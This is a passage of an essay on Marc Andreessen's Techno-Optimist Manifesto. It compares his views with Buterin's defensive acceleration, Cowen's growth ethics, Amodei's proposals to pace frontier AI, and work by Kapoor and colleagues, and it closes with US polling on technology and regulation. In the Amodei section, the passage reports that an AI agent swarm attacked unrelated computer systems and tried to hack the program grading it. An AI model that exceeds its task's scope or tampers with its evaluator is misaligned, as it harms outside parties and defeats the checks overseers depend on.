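Andreessen is harshest on the precautionary principle, which he defined to Pethokoukis as the idea that nobody should be allowed to introduce a technology until they have proved it harmless. He is right to reject that standard, since nobody could have proved fire or the bicycle harmless. But hardly any safety rules require such proof. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy, which is poisonous, when trials show that it helps patients more than it hurts them. By attacking the most extreme version of precaution, Andreessen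 avoids discussing the ordinary version, even though his list also includes "risk management."

Andreessen's distinction between people and ideas is hard to maintain. If slowing AI is a form of murder, then people who slow it are murderers of some kind, which fits poorly with his view that they aren't bad people. The manifesto also attributes their views to *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for bitterness that hardens into moral values, and in the interview he said that some of them seem "emotionally dysregulated".

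Andreessen explains warnings from people who work in AI with the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers," which economists use for the alliance behind Prohibition. American religious campaigners wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it evil, and smugglers benefited from the ban. In AI, he argues, sincere believers in catastrophe provide cover for a few large companies that want rules too expensive for startups to follow. This does happen, and anyone who writes a safety rule should check whether small firms can comply with it. But a company can profit from a rule whether or not the danger is real, just as smugglers could profit from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was harmful. On the danger itself, Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay for a16z that AI is a computer program that people own and control, like any other technology. That factual claim became harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI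 paused training on its most capable model for about two weeks after its agents behaved in ways nobody intended.

Andreessen doesn't think most people hold these bad ideas. He told Pethokoukis that the masses are "actually quite optimistic and quite happy", citing their love of smartphones as proof, and that he was criticizing elites, who write the rules and can stop progress. He therefore treats public approval of technology as support for his side, although most people who approve of technology also want regulation.

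### Why the claims stand or fall together

Giving up any one of these claims would weaken the others. If Andreessen accepted that some good things, such as clean air, don't come from growth and sometimes compete with it, slowing a technology would do good as well as harm, and regulators would be right to weigh the two. If he accepted that markets often fail to pass the gains on, faster growth might need taxes or unions before it reached most people, and he could no longer call innovation philanthropic without checking who got the money. If he accepted that an invention can do damage that later inventions don't repair, he would have to accept that risk managers are useful.

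Andreessen believes there is no material problem, even one that technology created, "that cannot be solved with more technology". Anyone who believes this can treat every harm as a reason to speed up rather than as evidence against doing so.

Converse would have called this strong constraint. Andreessen sees it in his opponents, and told Pethokoukis that if he knows your opinion on nuclear power, "I basically know all of your other political views". That may be nearly true of the activists and columnists he argues with, but Converse's surveys give good reason to doubt that it is true of everyone else.

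### Is everything good downstream of growth?

*Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out that anyone can agree with parts of the text in a broad sense, since progress is usually good, but that Andreessen is asking for much more. His treatment of growth is a clear example. He quotes the economist Paul Collier, who said that growth is "not a cure-all", and in the next sentence asserts that everything good comes from it. Collier's claim is plausible, because countries that stay poor can't fix much else. Andreessen's stronger claim is false, because friendship and fair courts existed in societies that barely grew, and some rich countries don't have fair courts.

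Andreessen's call for growth without limit also needs more explanation than he gives it. He would like to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply the total by 1,000. An American uses roughly 9 kilowatts of power on average. Eight billion people at that level would use about 72 terawatts (trillions of watts), and multiplying by 1,000 gives 72,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so even perfectly clean power on this scale would warm the planet by something like 30 degrees Celsius. Andreessen could reply that people will have settled other planets by then, or that growth can come from doing more with less, an idea he takes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. The second reply is sensible, since plenty of valuable software uses little power, but accepting it means dropping his demand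 to drive energy "to infinity", at least on Earth.

His argument about population has a similar problem. He says developed societies are depopulating all over the world, and later that material abundance "ultimately means more people", perhaps 50 billion or more. So far, people in richer countries have had fewer children. He may think much greater abundance would reverse this, but he gives no reason to expect it.

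### Distribution

Critics on the left mostly object to how the gains from technology are shared, and many don't object to the technology itself. In Jacobin's *Atlas Smug* (2014), an open letter written nine years before the manifesto, a critic answered Andreessen's claim that people who would slow technology to save jobs are punishing consumers. The critic pointed out that taxi drivers who protested against Uber wanted bargaining power over wages and weren't trying to keep apps out of their cabs, and that most Americans like science and technology but also worry about unemployment. Stephen Downes, responding to a16z's case about AI and jobs, accepts that new technology has historically increased both employment and wealth, but says that scarcity persisted because people didn't share the wealth.

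Andreessen replied to Pethokoukis that workers don't need to force employers to raise wages. He argued that a company pays a worker about as much as she adds to its output, and if it pays less, a competitor will hire her. Technology raises what she adds, so it raises her wage. He thinks the idea is counterintuitive and says people who finally grasp it have "almost like a little religious experience".

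This is standard economics, and over two centuries it has worked out roughly as he says. But wages depend on what one more worker adds, which is different from output per worker. If software matches a human translator at one cent per page, a translation company's output per employee rises sharply, but one more translator adds only about a cent per page. Her wage rises only if there is still valuable work she can do that the software can't do as cheaply.

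Andreessen also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because she earns far more in court than she would save by typing. However, if she could rent copies of herself for a dollar an hour, she would never pay him more than a copy would cost for the same typing. Under comparative advantage he can always find some work, but the pay may be too low to live on.

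### Unpriced harm and technologies of mixed value

Andreessen lists air conditioning among the inventions that solved a human problem. For decades, manufacturers used refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons, which drifted into the upper atmosphere and damaged the ozone layer. The price of an air conditioner didn't reflect this damage. Chemists eventually found substitutes, so Andreessen is right that technology solved the problem. But companies switched because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the old chemicals, after scientists had warned about them for years. Without the warnings and the treaty, the substitutes would have had few buyers.

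On climate change, he replies that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago, that nuclear power could have solved the problem, and that the Soviet Union treated nature worse than capitalist countries did. He is right about Soviet pollution, and his argument for nuclear power is good. The per-person comparison is misleading, because the American population has roughly tripled in that time and warming depends on total emissions.

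Andreessen acknowledged to Pethokoukis that many technologies do both serious good and serious harm. He called them "double-edged swords" and said people have used fire as a weapon ever since they tamed it. He thinks people should "harness the good" and deal with the bad while moving forward. On this account, he disagrees with most regulators only about whether to look for harm before a release or wait for it to appear. Waiting works badly when nobody can undo the harm, and his manifesto makes no exception for such cases.

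The best economic argument for Andreessen's position comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They start from the worry that technological progress has made a civilization-ending disaster more likely, especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI, but use economic models to argue that growth can lower the total danger, partly because a richer society will give up more consumption to be safe. A society gets that benefit only if it spends some of its wealth on safety, however, which Andreessen's list of enemies would discourage.

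### Jobs and regulation since 2024

Andreessen's political message became narrower after the manifesto. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups, and argued that American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue. In the manifesto, Andreessen had promised abundance to the whole world, though he also wanted America and its allies to be strong.

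His statements on jobs have become bolder. The uncutnews article *Mr. „Tech-Optimist“ Marc Andreessen nennt Ängste vor KI-Arbeitsplatzverlusten „alles Fake“* reports that in January 2025 he argued that if AI made wages collapse, productivity would also soar and prices would fall to near zero. He was describing a hypothetical, so this doesn't contradict the manifesto's claim that technology raises wages, but it shows that he would regard even a collapse of wages as good news. By April 2026 he dismissed the collapse altogether, writing that "'AI job loss' narratives are all fake" and pointing to a rise in job openings for software engineers.

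The evidence so far mostly supports him. Fortune (2026) reports that in May his firm cited an Atlanta Fed paper in which more than 90% of companies estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years, along with a Yale study that mostly found stability. But Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. All of these findings come from years when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

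That same month, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Andreessen praised AI workers because a bot "never gets drunk, never gets sick, never gets high" and never files HR complaints. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that he also described programmers who now work longer hours than ever, because their coding agents sit idle while they sleep. He thought they were ecstatic. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, responded that the government should tax AI agents more than workers.

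When Rogan challenged Andreessen to sell AI to the audience, Andreessen stammered for about thirty seconds and then compared it to alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image from his manifesto. According to the Polish site Spider's Web, in *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), he gave no example of anything AI would improve for anyone.

On November 16, 2026, Andreessen made a surprising prediction at the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, where he co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity. He said that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" because AI will change the economy less than either group expects. According to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026), he divides the economy into fast sectors, such as electronics and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing,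 which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He argued that regulations and other barriers in the slow sectors will limit both job losses and productivity gains, and that growth may stagnate.

Andreessen had already described this theory three years earlier, when he told Pethokoukis that the price of a college degree was heading toward a million dollars and that of a wall-sized television toward a hundred. But his forecast is much lower than in 2023, when he predicted an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights". He may also be underestimating the slow sectors. At the same conference, Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that AI transcription was saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day.

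Andreessen's moral position seems unchanged. His firm reposted the episode he and Horowitz had recorded about the manifesto, and he still names regulation as the main obstacle. Much of the industry has moved toward slowing AI development, which would be a form of murder by the manifesto's standard. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed.

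The new forecast weakens that accusation and also his promise about wages. Families spend much of their money on housing, health care and education, and if prices there can't fall, a worker who loses her wages to AI can buy cheap televisions but still owes the same rent. He would answer that governments should deregulate those sectors, and for housing he has a strong case. But then the good outcome he predicts depends on political reforms that may never come. The lives that faster AI would save depend on reforms too. If the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* is right that most of the barriers he describes are choices by Congress, state legislatures and licensing boards, then a hospital that can't adopt this year's model won't save anyone with next year's, and a laboratory that spends three extra months on testing causes far fewer deaths than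 he implied.

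## Pro-technology doctrines that accept caution

Andreessen's claims support one another so closely that he could hardly accept much caution without giving up several of them. But other people who admire technology or growth have also written down their reasons, and some of them want to hold back parts of what they admire. One coherent example is enough to show that belief in progress can accompany caution, so the public's caution doesn't necessarily mean it has failed to work out its beliefs. A handful of examples can't show which combination is more common, but comparing them with the manifesto helps identify which of its premises rules out caution.

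### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin published his essay on techno-optimism a month after Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with much of it. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, with only brief dips for the world wars and the Spanish flu. He thinks American drug regulators are far too conservative, and he shares Andreessen's concern about the unseen deaths that delay causes. He wrote that he departs from open enthusiasm "with a heavy heart".

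He departs from it because he cares about the direction of progress as well as the amount. New technology often fixes the problems that old technology caused, but he thinks this happens only when people set out to fix them. Solar panels, for example, became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

Vitalik Buterin calls his position d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy and "differential". He argues that people should speed up technologies that make protecting easier than attacking, and should prefer protection that doesn't depend on a central authority. He traces the idea to "differential technology development", a principle from the effective altruism literature.

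In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket devices can detect it in the air a day after scientists publish its sequence, buildings already filter their air, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine within weeks from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak ends in two months without anyone having to order a lockdown. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and the filters halve that to 1.5, then masks and staying home could cut it by another 40% to 0.9, so each round of infections would be smaller than the last.

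Buterin also thinks easy defense keeps societies free, because when attacking is easy, frightened people look for a protector, and the protector may never give up power.

As described so far, d/acc only asks people to build more of certain things. AI safety researchers argued that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, good air filters and secure computers won't be ready in time, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this compelling and extended d/acc in 2025 to address it. He had already seen how quickly a rule for slowing dangerous work could become outdated. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin shared Verdon's worry about rules with the wrong scope and looked for ones that would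 still work when the technology changed.

He prefers legal liability, under which courts could make users, developers, and companies that offer AI as a service pay for the damage AI does. He would also consider holding people liable if an AI hacks their equipment during a catastrophe, which would give hospitals and power companies a strong reason to secure their computers.

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own military, which he considers one of the most likely sources of disaster. He calls both liability and the chip controls stopgaps,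 since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He rejects a general slowdown because delay is harmful and whoever cheats gets ahead, although he grants that the world has so far done fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Accelerationists reply that this is the central control Verdon warned about. Buterin's design partly meets the objection, because nobody holding the switch can use it to favor one company or country. But the chips need all three signatures, so any one body could shut down the world's AI data centers by refusing to sign. Buterin would have to explain who appoints the signers and who can dismiss them.

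Buterin has some evidence that people worry more about a monopoly on advanced AI than about delay. In 2023 he asked his followers on three social platforms whether they would rather have one body monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. The monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and a majority chose to wait in all nine polls. His followers are not a random sample, but their answer is sensible, because a delay for everyone gives no one a head start, though it does give power to whoever enforces it.

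An accelerationist can also ask who decides which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. Buterin admits that many cases are unclear but thinks the principle is still useful, just as people value freedom while disagreeing about whether taxes reduce it. 80,000 Hours introduced him by saying that his essay had won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who feared it.

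Buterin can accept caution because he sees technology as many separate things, so he can speed some up and hold others back. His case for a worldwide off switch also depends on his belief that superintelligent AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity.

### Cowen's growth with limits

The economist Tyler Cowen is closer to Andreessen than Buterin is, because he also puts growth at the center of his ethics. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argued that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable growth in what he calls Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, unpaid work at home and a pleasant environment to the usual measures of output.

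Cowen's case rests on compounding. An economy that grows 1% a year is about 2.7 times as large after one century and 7 times as large after two. At 2% a year, it is about 7.2 times as large after one century and 52 times as large after two. Some people may be worse off in the faster economy for a while, but eventually nearly everyone in it is better off than they would have been in the slower one, so Cowen thinks growth settles many disputes about whose interests should come first.

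The argument works only if people in the distant future count, and Cowen insists that they do. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 5%, one life today would outweigh about 17,000 lives two hundred years from now, which he thinks nobody should accept.

Cowen places two limits on growth. It must respect human rights, which he treats as nearly absolute, so a government may not kill an innocent person to raise output. It must also be sustainable, which rules out any policy that makes civilization more likely to collapse, however fast the economy grows in the meantime. He sets the second limit because most of the benefit of growth lies far in the future, and a collapse would destroy it. He wants governments to ask how to make civilization more stable and how to deal with environmental problems, as well as how to grow faster.

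The manifesto has no equivalent of the second limit. Andreessen treats stagnation as the main threat to growth, and he thinks people who warn about collapse help cause stagnation.

However, Cowen's limit gives no way to judge how dangerous a particular technology is. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause development, Cowen agreed with the accelerationists and argued on his blog for going ahead. He thought that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of AI well enough to trust any detailed story of disaster, and that America shouldn't let China take the lead.

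Accelerationists could also use Cowen's requirement that civilization remain stable to argue against caution in general. If people in a stagnant society fight over how to divide existing wealth, as Andreessen argues, a rule that slows growth can make civilization less stable. Cowen would agree, but a government would still have to judge whether caution or the lack of it is the greater danger.

### Amodei's case for pacing

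Dario Amodei's caution is harder for accelerationists to dismiss, because he runs one of the companies they want to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has personal experience of the harm from delay that Andreessen warns about. He nonetheless concluded that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

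He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, and progress had become much faster. Then, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

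Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so they can check whether the companies do what they promise. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

On November 30 Amodei turned this into proposals for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Developers could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do to caps on computing power, whereas Buterin thinks controls on computing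 power are more durable. Amodei didn't say where the limits should be.

Near the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This premise supports caution because it implies that time spent on careful work can lower the risk. If the chance were fixed, waiting would only postpone the cures AI could bring. The premise also limits how much delay he can justify, since a laboratory that did nothing for three months would be no safer afterward.

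Critics who want to go much further than Amodei doubt that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

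Accelerationists have answered that the plan trusts the wrong people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the reaction of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who said that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This objection is strong against the power to block a model or extend a wait, which requires an official's judgment, but much weaker against the basic waiting period, which takes little discretion to enforce.

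Le Pogam also argued that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, so they would presumably never apply to Argil. They would apply to a startup that hoped to overtake Anthropic, which would have to learn to comply while its older rivals already knew how. Karpf (2026), who is not an accelerationist, raises a related suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to set, and is about to sell shares to the public. But Karpf thinks an unregulated race is the worst arrangement of all, so he sees the suspicion as a reason to keep the industry from policing itself. Amodei now says much the same about self-regulation, and wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines.

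The remaining problem is competition from rivals. Anthropic has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four models between mid-October and November 18. A law could bind both companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If the lead is six months, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore pairs pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. Buterin dislikes this approach because it means trusting one side and not the other, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Amodei's approach gives China less reason to cooperate, but Buterin's needs China's cooperation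 from the start.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) focuses more on what happens after a laboratory has built something than on the pace of AI research. It sorts opinions on a two-by-two chart. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as slow organizations and professional rules, that hold back a new ability's effects.

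People who take only AI's power seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The chart puts many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower research as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want technology to fit existing institutions. Few people take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organization, STABL, to do so.

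In their medical example, an enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic replies that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. They think the skeptic is right but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them useless. Andreessen's forecast for the slow sectors of the economy starts from the same observation, but he mostly wants to remove the barriers, whereas they regard institutions as a source of stability that badly needs reform.

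They support slowing a change when the delay gives people time to shape it, and oppose it when protecting the status quo becomes the goal. Andreessen would like their examples of unjustified delay, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their caution mostly focuses on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't think safety can depend only on making models well-behaved or restricting who has them.

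Some pro-technology doctrines accept caution because they hold that technology's effects depend on institutions, which change more slowly than software. An accelerationist would reply that these institutions are incumbents with an interest in delay, such as a bar association reviewing its own rules on legal advice from machines. That is a good argument for having someone else review the rules, but not for abolishing them, because without required trials a doctor who received a thousand AI-designed drugs couldn't tell which of them worked.

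Their position is weakest against a disaster that arrives quickly. Reforming an agency takes years, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months. They answer in part that AI may not be speeding up its own development as much as he thinks. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But they published that result in the summer of 2026 and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

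### Which premise lets caution in

Distinguishing between technologies makes caution easier, because a person who separates air filters from engineered viruses can restrict work on the viruses and lose very few of the benefits of progress. But the distinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for caution. Buterin's principle suggests that cautious optimists see many technologies, while accelerationists see one force that people can only speed up or slow down. Andreessen and Cowen don't fit this division neatly. Andreessen often writes as if there were only one technology, but he has also called many technologies double-edged swords, and he still opposes holding back the dangerous ones because he expects later inventions to repair the damage. Cowen mostly treats growth as a single total, yet he accepts limits on it.

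Beliefs about what AI is don't explain the difference either, because people with different views of it accept caution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. Buterin thinks it could become a separate species and replace humans as the dominant one.

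The belief that growth must not endanger survival matters much more. Without it, Buterin would still want air filters but would have no reason to want a switch for the world's data centers, and Cowen would still require growth to respect rights but would otherwise allow any gamble. If Andreessen adopted it, he would have to count a disaster that ends growth among the risks of moving fast.

Kapoor and colleagues are harder to group with the others because their argument doesn't depend on the end of civilization. They hold a weaker version of the same belief, that more technology doesn't repair every harm by itself, because institutions have to do part of the repairing and need time to do it. The end of civilization is the extreme case, in which nobody is left to repair anything. Andreessen rejects even the weaker version of this belief.

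A person can accept that growth should not endanger human survival and still oppose a particular rule, as Cowen did in 2023. The objections that a slowdown would strengthen incumbents, rival states or central control are all of this kind. They concern who would gain power, and they would be just as strong if growth were only one good among many and markets were not intelligent. An accelerationist who relied on them alone would have to welcome a safety rule that avoided all three dangers. Andreessen lists risk management among his enemies and gives readers no reason to look for such a rule.

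## What the public likes about technology and what it wants restrained

Buterin, Cowen and Amodei explained in print how someone can admire technology and still want to restrain part of it. Evidence about the general public's views comes mainly from short survey questions. YouGov asked some of the most useful ones in early 2026, because it asked about technology as a whole as well as AI.

Between February 18 and March 1, YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens. Of these, 62% said technology had affected their own lives positively, and 11% said negatively. They were less enthusiastic about its effects on society, which 49% called positive and 26% negative. Most (67%) wanted more regulation of technology companies, while 14% wanted no change, 4% wanted less, and the rest weren't sure. Forty percent were at least somewhat concerned that a technology could end the human race.

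Andreessen was right that most people are happy with their gadgets, but only 4% clearly share his view of regulation. Some of those who want no change may also sympathize with him.

YouGov also asked about six technologies separately. These figures add together the "very" and "somewhat" answers, so some may be off by a point.

| Technology | Positive for society | Negative for society | Positive for own life |
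| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 76% | 5% | 72% |
| The internet | 66% | 16% | 72% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 21% | 65% |
| Television | 57% | 15% | 55% |
| AI | 29% | 44% | 30% |
| Social media | 26% | 53% | 35% |

People evidently judge each technology separately, and newness alone doesn't explain which ones they distrust. Americans have had about twenty years to get used to social media, yet more of them think it has harmed society than think AI has. Television does give accelerationists some hope that distrust can fade, since it alarmed many parents in its early days and most people now approve of it.

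People most like that technology keeps them better informed. About three quarters said it had improved their general knowledge and their awareness of current events. Their main worries also involve information, with 84% concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. Concern about children's development was close behind.

Many Americans distrust both technology companies and the government that would regulate them. In YouGov's poll, 47% of respondents trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, 37% trusted the US government, and 22% trusted politicians. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked about AI in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively,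 and about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop it responsibly. Accelerationists often argue that regulators are incompetent, and much of the public agrees but still wants more regulation.

### How much two totals can show

In YouGov's sample, 62% feel helped by technology and 67% want more regulation. Even if all of the 38% who don't feel helped want more regulation, at least 29% of the sample must both feel helped and want more regulation.

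smallest possible overlap = 62 + 67 − 100 = 29

At least 29% of the sample both feel helped by technology and want its makers regulated more. Overall, 56% have little or no trust in the US government to use technology responsibly, so by the same arithmetic at least 23% share that distrust and still want more regulation.

Few people both feel helped by technology and want less regulation. Even if all 4 people who want less regulation feel helped, they make up only about 6% of the 62 who do. Sampling error doesn't change much here, since the smallest overlap between the two larger groups would still be 23% if both totals were three points too high.

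YouGov's totals don't show whether the two opinions are connected. Of every 100 people, between 29 and 62 could both feel helped and want more regulation. If 29 do, then 47% of the people who feel helped want more regulation, compared with 100% of everyone else. Liking technology would then strongly predict less demand for rules, roughly as Andreessen would expect. If 62 do, then everyone who feels helped wants more regulation, compared with 5 of the other 38, or 13%, and liking technology would strongly predict wanting rules. The totals would also be the same if 67% of each group wanted more regulation, and the constraint between the two opinions would then be zero.

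Smaller totals leave the overlap between two views even less certain. With 62% feeling helped by technology and 40% worrying that it could end the human race, anywhere from 2% to 40% of the sample could hold both views. To find the actual share, a pollster has to break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other.

### What people who like AI want

From February 17 to March 20, 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. Overall, 65% said too little and 8% said too much. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that the share saying too little was 83% among people who expected AI's effect to be very negative, 57% among those who expected equal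 amounts of good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive effect.

The two opinions are somewhat related, since the most optimistic people are 40 points less likely than the most pessimistic to want more regulation. But hardly any of the optimists hold Andreessen's position. Of the people who expected a very positive effect, 53% said the government had regulated AI about the right amount, which leaves at most about 4% who said it had regulated too much.

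This group is only about 7% of the sample, or some 90 people, so its percentages could easily be ten points off in either direction. An accelerationist could point out that American governments had passed few rules written for AI by early 2026, so people content with the existing amount wanted very little regulation. That is a fair point about these 53%, if they knew how little regulation there was, but it doesn't apply to the 43% who expected AI to do a great deal of good and still thought the government had done too little.

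Using AI a lot also doesn't turn people against regulation. The center interviewed most of the same people again in June and July, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down their answers by how often they had used AI in the past month. Of those who used it many times or almost every day, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate it and 6% said too much. Of those who never used it, 71% said too little and 13% said too much.

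Many people use AI at work because their employers require it, so using it isn't the same as liking it. Frequent users were evenly split on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, with 29% on each side. Only 9% of nonusers expected it to do more good than harm, so comparing the two groups still gives some evidence about the effect of liking AI.

Frequent users also expect AI to help in some areas and do harm in others. In the spring, 72% of them expected it to help medical research, and in the summer 69% expected it to harm personal privacy, almost the same share as among nonusers. The public as a whole was hopeful about medicine too, by 57% to 16%, so most Americans share the hope behind Andreessen's best argument for speed, which is that faster AI might save lives. But in each of the other twelve areas the center asked about, including jobs and children's safety, more people expected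 harm than good.

Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August 2026 and found similar results. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the half of all adults who were. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on a hire, a loan or a prisoner's parole without human supervision, though 34% would let it assist with hiring. This caution is fairly specific, since the same person can want an AI to read her job application and a human to make the decision.

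The Rutgers team also found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the confident share rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats. Even so, the parties held similar views on strict regulation, which 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted. At least 13% of Republicans must therefore have been both confident in AI and in favor of regulating it strictly.

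### The same mixture before AI

People held this mixture of hope and unease long before ChatGPT. Since 1979, surveys used by the National Science Foundation have asked Americans whether they agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast." The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) reports that 53% agreed in 1979 and 51% in 2016. In between, agreement fell to 37% by 1990, stayed near there for most of the following decade and reached a low of 33% in 2004 before rising again. Different organizations ran the survey in 2001, 2004 and 2006, so the jump to 44% in 2006 may partly reflect a change of method.

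Large majorities also believed that science and technology would create more opportunities for the next generation. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology* reports that 82% held this view in 1992, 91% in 2016 and 88% in 2022. In 2022, however, 47% thought that science made life change too fast.

The overlap calculation is much more informative when the totals are this lopsided. In 2016, 91% of adults believed that science would create more opportunities for the next generation and 51% believed that it made life change too fast. At least 42% (51 + 91 − 100) therefore believed both, which is more than four fifths of those who thought change was too fast. In 2022 the minimum was 35%, or about three quarters of that group. Most people who complained about the speed of change therefore weren't saying that science was bad for the next generation.

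Part of this overlap may come from the question format. Both items were statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. Someone who agreed with both out of politeness would appear to have mixed feelings.

The Pew Research Center (2023) asked about the same subjects but avoided this problem by letting people say that developments in science were changing life too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 51% chose the right pace, 33% too quickly and 15% too slowly, so some of the earlier agreement probably did come from the question format. But only 8% in the same survey said that science had had a mostly negative effect on society, so at least a quarter of adults thought change was too quick and didn't think science had mostly done harm.

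Approval of science has since recovered a little. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 61% thought science had had a mostly positive effect on society, up from 57% in 2023 but well below the 73% of 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same survey, conducted in October 2025, 84% thought government spending on scientific research was worthwhile (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). Even among Republicans, 76% agreed, although 54% thought private investment alone would produce enough progress.

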